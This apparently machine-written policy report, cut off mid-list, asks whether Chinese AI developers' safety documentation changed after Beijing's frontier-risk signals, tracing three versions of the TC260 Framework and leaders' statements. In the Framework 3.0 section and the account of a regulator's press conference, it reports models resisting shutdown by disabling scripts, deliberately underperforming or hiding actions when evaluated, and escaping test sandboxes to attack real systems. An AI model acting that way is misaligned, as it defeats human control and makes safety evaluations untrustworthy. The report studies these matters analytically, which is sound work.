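# Whether Chinese AI developers changed their safety documentation after Beijing signalled concern about frontier AI risk

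## The question, the documents and how a change would show

Many of the strongest open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies. China's binding AI rules have mostly concerned what a chatbot may say. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls control over politically sensitive content the core driver of these rules. Between September 2024 and September 2026, however, Chinese authorities and leaders spoke increasingly openly about far more severe harms, such as large cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, and AI systems that people can no longer direct or shut down. The most detailed of these statements is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued in three versions.

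If the developers responded to Beijing's concern, the documents they publish with their models should have shifted their focus from compliance with content rules toward the severe risks of frontier AI. The shift should also have come after the authorities spoke and because they spoke, though causation is much harder to establish than timing.

### Four developers and what they publish

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model caused the chip maker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Zhipu AI, which grew out of Tsinghua University and now goes by Z.ai in English, makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, which developers around the world build on.

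A developer may publish a technical report with a new model, describing how it built the model and how the model scored on standard tests. A model card is much shorter and accompanies the downloadable files. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google introduced the format in 2019, with nine sections on topics such as intended use, metrics and training data. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that the format does not explicitly include security. A system card covers the whole product, including the filters, tools and data around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from the model's interaction with its surroundings. The difference is important for open-weight models because whoever downloads the weights does not get the filters that run on the developer's servers.

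Model cards vary widely in what they contain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main repository for them, as of January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 had fields specific to safety. The amount of safety vocabulary depended on who had made the model. Cards from Meta and Google used a lot of it, and Qwen's used little. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation.

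Documentation style, then, depends largely on the developer, so it makes more sense to compare a developer's releases with its own earlier ones than to compare a Qwen card with a Google one. Counting keywords is also a poor measure of change. In a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found frequent mentions of safety evaluation but few cards that described it in any depth.

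### Two things called safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan (2024) warns in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the word blurs the line between extreme risks and a much wider range of concerns, from a model's cybersecurity to the policing of political topics. This report needs to distinguish between two of the word's senses.

Content security is the regulatory aim of keeping illegal, politically forbidden or socially harmful material out of a model's output. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a standard that took effect in November 2025 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and cover 31 listed risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. The project asked three Chinese models its own question, "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural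 preservation exchange programs?" Sample questions written to accompany the standard treat that subject as a matter of "undermining national unity". GLM-4.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 returned a stock reply that named no programme. Qwen3 named some and praised the government's work in the region.

Frontier risk is severe harm that the most capable AI systems could cause or enable. Tests for it usually set the model a task. One test checks whether a model in the middle of a long job will disable software intended to shut it down. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group found DeepSeek's latest model could still do so, although its safety controls were stronger than those of earlier versions. Other tests measure skill. PACEbench, a benchmark described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), checks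 whether a model can carry out cyberattacks on its own in realistic settings.

Lists of frontier risks overlap in substance but differ in detail. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used seven headings: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 has four: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The policy uses the term "systemic risk" throughout but, according to the business daily 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), treats "frontier risk" as a synonym.

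Results from content tests and frontier-risk tests also need to be read differently. The regulator knows beforehand what a good answer to a content question looks like, and often it is a refusal. In a frontier-risk test, a refusal is much less informative because it doesn't show what the model could do if it complied. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the refusals away. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) put this danger near the centre of their account of open-weight risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer could therefore report an excellent refusal rate while telling readers almost nothing about whether its model helps a competent person build a weapon.

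Chinese researchers themselves distinguish "content risk" from "frontier risk". *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai AI Lab toolkit that sorts its benchmarks under these two headings. On content risk, the Qwen3 series shared the top tier with Anthropic's Claude models, while DeepSeek's models fell in the third of four tiers and Kimi's in the fourth. On frontier risk, no model led in every category, and a high overall rank did not rule out a severe failure on one particular risk. The two headings overlap somewhat. HarmBench, which the toolkit files under content risk, touches on severe misuse because it includes requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it measures whether the model refuses.

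The ambiguity of *anquan* has already led to disagreement. In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read it as evidence that Chinese and Western developers agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project objected that ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to the content standard, and that the pledge probably used *anquan* in the same sense. The surrounding text can show which sense is meant. When a Communist Party decision of July 2024 called for an AI *anquan* oversight system, Sheehan took it to mean large-scale threats to public safety, because the clause appeared among provisions on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, and a different section covered AI-generated content. Likewise, a developer's promise of "safe" AI is evidence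 of concern about frontier risk only if the text names the harm.

### The logic of a natural experiment

In an ordinary experiment the researcher decides who gets the treatment. In a natural experiment an outside event does so, on a known date, and the researcher compares outcomes before and after. A before-and-after comparison is weak by itself, since the outcome may have been changing anyway. It therefore needs a comparison group that the event did not reach. When one state raises its minimum wage and a neighbouring state does not, economists can follow employment in both. The estimated effect is the change in the first state minus the change in the second:

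effect = (after − before, where the event happened) − (after − before, where it did not)

The event studied here is a signal, meaning a dated public act or statement in which a Chinese authority, leader or state-backed body expresses concern about frontier AI risk. The outcome is what developers then write about their models.

A statement from Beijing reaches every Chinese developer on the same day, so China has no unaffected group to use as a comparison. The nearest substitutes are makers of open-weight models elsewhere, such as Mistral in France or Google with its Gemma models. They watched the same technical progress and read the same research, but had no Chinese regulator to satisfy. However, they have their own regulators, and their documentation habits were already different. Comparing them with Chinese developers can show whether safety documents were growing everywhere, but not exactly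 how much those in China would have changed without the signals.

The method also rests on assumptions, and several of them are under strain in this case.

One assumption of a before-and-after comparison is that the developer neither anticipated the signal nor helped to write it. If a company sat on the drafting committee, its own views may lie behind both the signal and its later documents, so the signal need not have caused any change in them. Sheehan and Singer note that the second version of the Framework, from September 2025, thanks Alibaba and Huawei among its contributors, so it is hardly an outside event for Alibaba's Qwen. Companies also commonly anticipate signals. The 2025 content standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, and companies that follow such drafts can adjust well before the official date. Either problem makes the periods before and after the signal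 look too similar, which tends to hide a real effect.

The method also assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. Over these two years, models became far more capable, and a developer with a more dangerous model has more risks to document, whatever Beijing says. Foreign law also changed. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law both require developers to disclose safety risks for models above certain training-compute thresholds. Overlooking these other influences would produce the opposite error, attributing to Beijing's signals changes that they did not cause.

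Finally, the documents must be datable. A technical report usually carries a date, and its earlier versions usually remain available. A model card is a text file that the developer can edit at any time, though the repository normally preserves the edit history. Pages on a company's website are the hardest to date, because the company can rewrite them without leaving a public trace.

### A scale for what a document discloses

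A before-and-after comparison needs an outcome measure that applies to every document in the same way. The following scale runs from 0 to 5, and a document receives the highest level it reaches.

| Level | What the release document contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on safety |
| 1 | Content-safety scores or refusal rates |
| 2 | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) that includes some severe misuse prompts |
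| 3 | A frontier risk, named and discussed |
| 4 | Results of a dangerous-capability evaluation for that model |
| 5 | A release decision tied to such results |

The levels show only rank, so level 4 is not twice level 2, and an average across releases would have no clear meaning. Some steps also take more effort than others. A developer can write a paragraph about loss of control in an afternoon, so a rise from 2 to 3 is weak evidence. A dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can materially help with a frontier risk, takes expertise and computing time and may produce an embarrassing result. A rise from 3 to 4 is therefore better evidence of a company's priorities.

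OpenAI's published commitments illustrate the top of the scale. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI undertakes to release its capability evaluations for each category of risk that it tracks, which would be level 4, and "our reasoning for the deployment decision", which would be level 5. Level 5 is especially important for open-weight developers. A company that offers a model only through its own service can withdraw it if a problem emerges, but published weights cannot be recalled, as Tse and colleagues stress. For open-weight developers, the decision to release is therefore the last point at which a test result can make a difference.

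A low level means that a developer disclosed little or nothing, which can happen for more than one reason. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised its documentation for mentioning no safety testing before release, but acknowledged that the company might have run tests without publishing them. The scale cannot distinguish between these cases because it measures only what the developer discloses, and a developer's conduct may be better or worse than its documents suggest. For the same reason, an outside group's test of a model does not raise the level of the developer's own document.

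This report counts text published at launch separately from text the developer added later. Launch text shows what the company was ready to say when it decided to release the model, while later text may be a response to a critic, a customer or an official. Separating them also keeps the dates accurate. Suppose a model came out in August 2025 and its developer added a passage on biological weapons to its card that November, after the second Framework. If the passage were filed under the launch date, it would appear to predate the signal, and a possible effect of the signal would be counted as evidence against one. Late additions are common. Of 31 Chinese releases for which the research firm SemiAnalysis found safety results, only nine had them by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

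Company-wide policies need separate treatment too. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers and sets out how the company approves a release. If this statement of intent counted toward each model's level, every DeepSeek model would rise on the same day, including those released long before without any mention of the risks in question. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. The gap between what a company promises in general and what it reports about a given model is worth measuring, and a single score would hide it.

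### How little a few releases can prove

Each of the four developers releases only a few flagship models a year. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 of 8 flagship releases reached level 3 before a signal and 3 of 8 did after it. The share would have tripled, from 12.5% to 37.5%, and a headline could fairly report that.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables of counts, measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap at least this large. It takes as given that 4 of the 16 releases reached level 3 and assumes that the signal made no difference, so any 4 of the 16 were equally likely to be the ones that did. There are 1,820 ways to choose 4 releases out of 16. In 448 of them, one release falls before the signal and three after, and in another 448 it is the reverse. All four come after the signal in 70 and before it in another 70. These splits are all at least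 as lopsided as the one in the invented example, and they total 1,036 of the 1,820 possibilities. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.57, which means that a gap at least this large would appear more than half the time if the signal had no effect.

With eight releases on each side, the count would have to rise from 1 to 6 to get below the customary threshold of 0.05, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. The same tripling would need about four times as many releases to reach a similar p-value, with 4 of 32 before and 12 of 32 after. A p-value above the threshold would not show that a signal had no effect, because a moderate effect is hard to distinguish from none with numbers this small.

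The test is probably less informative than the arithmetic suggests, because it treats the sixteen releases as independent. A developer that writes a section on frontier risk for one model will tend to copy it into the next, so three releases at level 3 may reflect one decision. With only four developers making a few such decisions each, the sample is too small for a statistical test to show much.

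Much of the argument has to rest on other evidence, such as wording, the order of events and the reasons developers give. Using the Framework's categories suggests a different influence from using "systemic risk", a term in the EU's AI Act. Shared vocabulary is suggestive at best, since all of these texts draw on the same international research, but an unusual phrase or an identical list is less likely to be a coincidence. The order of events can rule out some explanations. Zhipu signed an international set of frontier safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, four months before the first Framework appeared, so the Framework cannot have led it to sign. Stated reasons are harder to judge because a Chinese company has grounds to flatter its regulator and reassure foreign customers, sometimes in the same document. They deserve most weight when the company acted on them to its own disadvantage,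 for example by delaying the publication of a model's weights.

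## The AI Safety Governance Framework in its three versions

TC260 has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's National Cybersecurity Week. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024, 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC orchestrated the release of the first version. Official announcements credit the CAC with guiding the other two.

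### Guidance that tends to become standards

None of the three versions is binding. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a law firm's note (Mark, 2024), describes 1.0 as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users. TC260 called that version "essential technical guidance" (China Daily, 2024), and the CAC called 2.0 a "technical document" when announcing it. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told Chinese state television that 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark for overseeing companies (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). By contrast, the national standard on AI agent security, which the standards authorities approved for drafting in July 2026, will be mandatory for companies once it takes effect.

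Companies still have reason to read the Framework closely because, as Sheehan and Singer describe, TC260 turns parts of it into standards. In January 2025, four months after 1.0, the committee released a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement it, and those on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by that October. Ten days after releasing 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. A developer could reasonably use the Framework to predict later obligations.

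Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for domestic readers, partly because it launched the framework at a domestic event even though the UN General Assembly was only a week away. The official English translations and the references to global consensus, however, suggest a diplomatic purpose. If Sheehan and Singer are right, Chinese developers were among the intended audience, and it makes sense to look for a response in the developers' documents.

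### Version 1.0: severe risks in a long list

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides 26 risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Most have little to do with frontier risk. These include biased training data, hallucination, leaks of business secrets and interruptions to the chip supply.

Four of the 26 risks listed concern frontier risk, and they are scattered across the list. Automated cyberattacks come under "cyberspace risks", along with harmful content and unlabelled AI output. Weapons come under "real-world risks", just after ordinary crime. Mass manipulation appears as "cognitive warfare". Loss of control is the last item, in a group of ethical risks, and follows an item on changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education.

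According to the weapons entry, AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It could also help design cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. The entry on loss of control is a single sentence about a future in which an AI system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

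A table at the end of the document pairs each risk with countermeasures. For weapons misuse, developers should remove features that could be abused and improve how they trace customers' use of a system. Under a separate item on training data, they should exclude sensitive material on these weapons. The only technical countermeasure for loss of control is to have effective emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. The table includes no test for whether a new model can copy itself.

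In version 1.0, TC260 only proposed grading. The authorities would classify AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and register those whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", which TC260 did not quantify. This is the closest version 1.0 comes to treating frontier models separately.

The framework presents open release mostly as a benefit. TC260 recommended sharing AI technology under open-source terms to make the supply chain more secure, and the only related risk it listed is that flaws in a foundation model will pass to models built on it. Some of the guidance also suits hosted services better than open weights. Under that guidance, developers should be able to roll a commercial version back to an earlier one, and service providers should reserve the right to cut off abusive users, but a developer can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights.

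### Version 2.0: a principle, a grading scale and open-source misuse

The 2025 version responded to a year in which reasoning models arrived and Chinese developers released many open-weight models. It added a third class, "derivative" risks, for wider effects on society such as job losses and energy use, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the 2025 version, so the list grew only slightly. The larger changes were in emphasis and detail.

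Loss of control became much more prominent in the second version. The first version had four governance principles, on inclusiveness, agile governance, combining technology with management, and cooperation. The second added a fifth, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and calls for people to keep final decision-making authority at critical stages. Sheehan and Singer also report a proposal for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. An operator can build such controls into a system it runs, but they offer little protection when someone else runs the model's weights on other computers.

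TC260 described how extremists and terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They could do so through retrieval-augmented generation, a method many AI products use, in which the model looks up documents and draws on them in its answer. The Framework calls this a "loss of control" over such knowledge, which is a different danger from an AI system that people cannot shut down. Sheehan and Singer think the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably take in dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses, during training.

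Version 2.0 changed the framework's countermeasures less than its description of the risks. Sheehan and Singer cite the exclusion of sensitive weapons data from training as one of the countermeasures in 2.0, but 1.0 already contained that measure in almost the same words. Even so, some Chinese experts thought the new version marked an important shift. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks from AI into policy considerations.

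The framework's treatment of open weights changed most. TC260 warned that defects could spread from an open model into everything built on it and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. In response to these risks, TC260 proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread. This addresses inherited defects but not criminals who deliberately retrain a sound model, so Sheehan and Singer have good reason to find it unsatisfying.

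Version 2.0 also turned the idea of grading into a scale. According to SESEC, it has five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. The first and last of these describe how a model is used, so the same model would presumably receive a low grade in a small translation app and a much higher one in a power company's control room. A developer that publishes weights doesn't know the scenario or the scale of use in advance, so the grading system gives it little to put on a model card.

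### Version 3.0: from future danger to reported behaviour

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins with models' shift from answering questions to carrying out tasks and the growing power of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It then raises a longer-term concern, saying that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models optimise their own learning and improve themselves recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control. In 2024 the committee had placed uncontrollable AI in the future, but the 2026 preface describes one possible route to it, self-acceleration, as already visible.

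Other wording changes follow the same pattern. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding principle in version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development, and the introduction to the principles calls for active study of shared norms on catastrophic AI risks.

TC260 still lists escape from human control among the derivative risks, but it has now added an entry on unexpected model behaviour to the first group, which covers flaws in models themselves. The entry describes how a model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

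A box beside this entry gives examples attributed to industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being evaluated, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result. Others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of isolated environments and intruded into real external systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges human control, the ability to interrupt a system and the validity of safety evaluations. The last of these matters for release documents, because a reassuring score in a technical report is weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test.

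A second box covers cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself. In research and testing, advanced models had repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broken out of the test environment and connected to outside networks. The accompanying entry includes agents that devise an attack to finish a legitimate task, even without a malicious user.

The drafters compare open and closed models. The company that makes a closed model designs the safeguards alone, and outsiders struggle to audit them. Anyone can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards on an open model, and its developer cannot repair every copy. This describes the problem more exactly than the passages on inherited flaws in the earlier versions. Users are responsible for part of the response. State television's interview with Wen, in the fuller text carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), describes red lines for people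 who download and use open models.

The largest addition concerns agents, AI systems that plan and act through software tools. The main text divides their risks into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty reasoning or planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. An appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents. It fills nine of the Chinese text's roughly 48 pages, nearly twice as many as the appendices on grading and trustworthy AI combined.

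### What TC260 asks developers to publish

The table compares the versions on the points that matter most for release documents.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risks | Cyberattacks, weapons, cognitive warfare, future loss of control | More on weapons knowledge; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Adds self-improvement, resistance to shutdown, deception of evaluators and autonomous cyberattacks |
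| Grading | Proposed, with registration above an unspecified threshold | Five levels, three factors | Same three factors, with an appendix on grading |
| Open-weight models | Encouraged; flaws may pass downstream | Defects spread; criminals train malicious models | Safeguards removable; no way to repair every copy |
| Testing | Regular safety tests | Safety measures for each stage of a system's life | Company self-assessment and third-party checks |
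| Records and reporting | Detailed test reports; incidents reported to authorities | Logs during operation; shared risk databases | Reviews and spot checks by regulators |
| Publication | Capabilities, limitations, uses and safety risks in general | No known request for frontier-risk results | No known request for frontier-risk results |

In version 1.0, TC260's instructions to developers mostly concern internal work. Developers should test regularly, define what each test covers, use methods such as sandbox simulations, and write detailed reports that analyse safety problems and propose improvements. TC260 does not tell them to publish those reports. It also does not specify tests for any frontier risk, so a developer could follow the instructions while running only content tests.

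Three other passages in 1.0 concern disclosure. One asks service providers to publicise a product's capabilities, limitations, target users and use cases. Another asks developers to tell providers and users where a product is suitable and which uses they prohibit. The broadest calls for proper disclosure of the principles, capacities, application scenarios and safety risks of AI technologies and products. On a generous reading, "safety risks" might include biological weapons or loss of control, but a paragraph naming the risk would still satisfy the request. Such a paragraph would be level 3 on the disclosure scale of 0 to 5. Level 4 requires the results of a dangerous-capability evaluation, which 1.0 does not ask anyone to publish.

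Under the framework, service providers should promptly report safety incidents and vulnerabilities to the "competent authorities". A company could do this without changing its model cards.

Neither the CAC's announcement of version 2.0 nor the analyses of it by SESEC, Geopolitechs, and Sheehan and Singer mention a request to publish frontier-risk results. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the safety guidelines, including the ability to return to earlier versions during development, checks on third-party tools before deployment, and logging and watermarking in operation.

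Official accounts of 3.0 describe more scrutiny, again by specialists and officials. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Li Yangchun, from one of the two drafting bodies named in the announcement, described a system that combines companies' self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Li also said companies should build safety into every step from design to retirement. An official from the other body called for regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Neither mentioned publishing the results.

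Version 1.0 contains no request for developers to publish a model's frontier-risk results. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 probably contain none either, but this is less certain because it is based on summaries, which can leave out clauses. The whole Framework is voluntary, so either way a developer whose technical report omits these risks has broken no rule.

The Framework does not ask developers to publish their test results, so a company's silence about frontier risk is poor evidence that it disregarded Beijing's signal. A developer that tests its models, files the reports internally and informs the authorities of incidents could still publish technical reports that never mention frontier risk. An outside reader could not distinguish it from a developer that ignores the Framework. A developer that does publish its results has done more than TC260 asked, which suggests an additional motive, such as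 foreign law, customers' demands or its own researchers' convictions.

A modest test is still possible, because a company that follows the Framework might adopt its categories, state prohibited uses or begin to name loss of control as a risk. Similarities to the first box in version 3.0 would be poor evidence of the Framework's influence, because the drafters took its examples from industry reports that a developer could have read independently.

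### Companies among the drafters

Version 1.0 does not name any company as a drafter, although Geopolitechs reports that TC260 gathered input from across the AI community. For 2.0, China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting and brought in companies, which Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, calls "leading enterprises". Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre as the lead drafters of 3.0. Both it and the preface to 3.0 say that companies took part, but neither identifies them.

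Companies routinely help draft TC260 documents. In January 2026 TC260 circulated a draft guide to the secure use of AI (*网络安全标准实践指南*, 2026). Its listed drafters include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group and a ByteDance subsidiary. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are not named, but the list ends with "and others".

A company in the drafting group can prepare early or put its own concerns into the text, which weakens the claim that the signal came from outside the firms. Companies may even have steered the drafters away from asking firms to publish, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

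The available records do not list DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot in any of the drafting groups, so the Framework is closer to an outside event for them than for Alibaba. However, regulators, research institutes and industry produced it jointly, and a small developer could have heard about its contents from any of them. The CAC guided each version, so each is good evidence of what the regulator was prepared to endorse, whoever first proposed the wording.

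## Leaders' remarks, the safety association and company pledges

A technical committee wrote the Framework. The Communist Party's leaders have far more authority but speak more vaguely, so the audience for a remark matters almost as much as its wording. Chinese officials can be expected to act on a warning addressed to them, but the same warning to foreigners may be mostly diplomacy.

### What leaders said, and to whom

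At its Third Plenum meeting in July 2024, the Party's Central Committee adopted a programme for the next five years that included the goal of an AI *anquan* supervision system. Sheehan took the clause to mean large-scale threats, but officials who later explained it disagreed about its scope. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the *People's Daily*, called for research on "frontier safety technology".

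Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, gave an interview on the decision that August. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. The examples of misuse in its summary are leaked personal data, fake information and infringement of intellectual property, rather than weapons or loss of control. Zhuang's interpretation of the decision probably mattered most to developers, because they answer to the CAC.

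In early 2025 Chinese officials took their warnings to foreign audiences. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top officials, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos in January against unrestrained competition in AI. In March China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of "opening Pandora's box" and urged the United States to cooperate. Both were talking about relations between states, so their remarks gave Chinese developers little to act on.

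The Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, held a study session on AI in April 2025, only its second on the subject. The audience was domestic. The official summary refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Because officials can build such systems, the summary is more than a general expression of worry. Outsiders see only summaries of these sessions, so it is still unclear which risks Xi Jinping had in mind.

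The Party's favourite formula, that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", is ambiguous. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) took its appearance in an essay on national security as a sign of concern about loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies is more cautious, noting in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "controllable" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

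Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He said countries had to weigh development against security risks and urgently needed a global consensus, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. He proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) describes the annual event as a channel for China's domestic and international vision for AI, so the audience included Chinese companies, but Li's proposal was for governments.

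Xi's language sharpened in 2026. In January he raised loss of control at a Politburo session, in a discussion of future technologies in general. On 8 July he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong", although the speech as a whole was upbeat.

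Nine days later Xi attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general also spoke at the opening (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*). In the official English text of his speech, Xi called for AI to be "always under human control" and for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He repeated the April 2025 list of monitoring, warning and emergency response, and added laws and regulations.

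Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. The bilingual text uses the word *shikong* (失控), which is much harder to read as a remark about censorship or imports than "controllable" is. However, the word appears only once in a long speech, and Xi did not mention weapons or cyberattacks. Two days later, a Xinhua commentary repeated the main phrases for domestic readers and reassured them that making AI trustworthy did not mean shackling its development.

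The specialists in DigiChina's forum disagree about what lay behind the speech. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group says safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI and thinks it has moved up because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Arcesati doubts that Xi shares the international safety community's concern with misaligned systems, and points to an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before that suggests a broader worry about preserving human judgement and power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects practical consequences, most likely more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. A developer that shared Schaefer's expectation had a reason to start documenting such tests before any rule required it.

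### Warnings from the regulator and the spy agency

Officials below the top leadership were more specific. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

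On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference in China. Wang said the risk of "extreme loss of control" called for high vigilance, according to CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang cited a series of recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real production systems.

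Nine days later Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that the regulator had flagged "loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". This is a fair summary on loss of control but needs qualifying on biology. Wang said that AI was lowering the barrier to entry in ethically sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, which could lead to breaches of research ethics. Wang raised this between the topics of false information and job losses, and did not mention pathogens or weapons. Version 1.0 of the Framework had gone further two years earlier by naming biological weapons.

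Wang's last item was "technological hegemony". Wang said certain countries were concocting false test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology. Hearing this from the regulator may have discouraged companies from publishing unflattering results about their own models, though how any company took it is guesswork.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, followed on 13 September with an article in a government outlet. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that Chinese policymakers had concentrated on immediate harms such as deepfakes until the hacking ability of the best models changed their view. But the models Chen named, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, were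 American. His article was about the danger of foreign models to Chinese infrastructure, which puts no obvious pressure on DeepSeek or Alibaba to write about the dangers of their own models.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is the body that China presents abroad as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It held its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight founding members:

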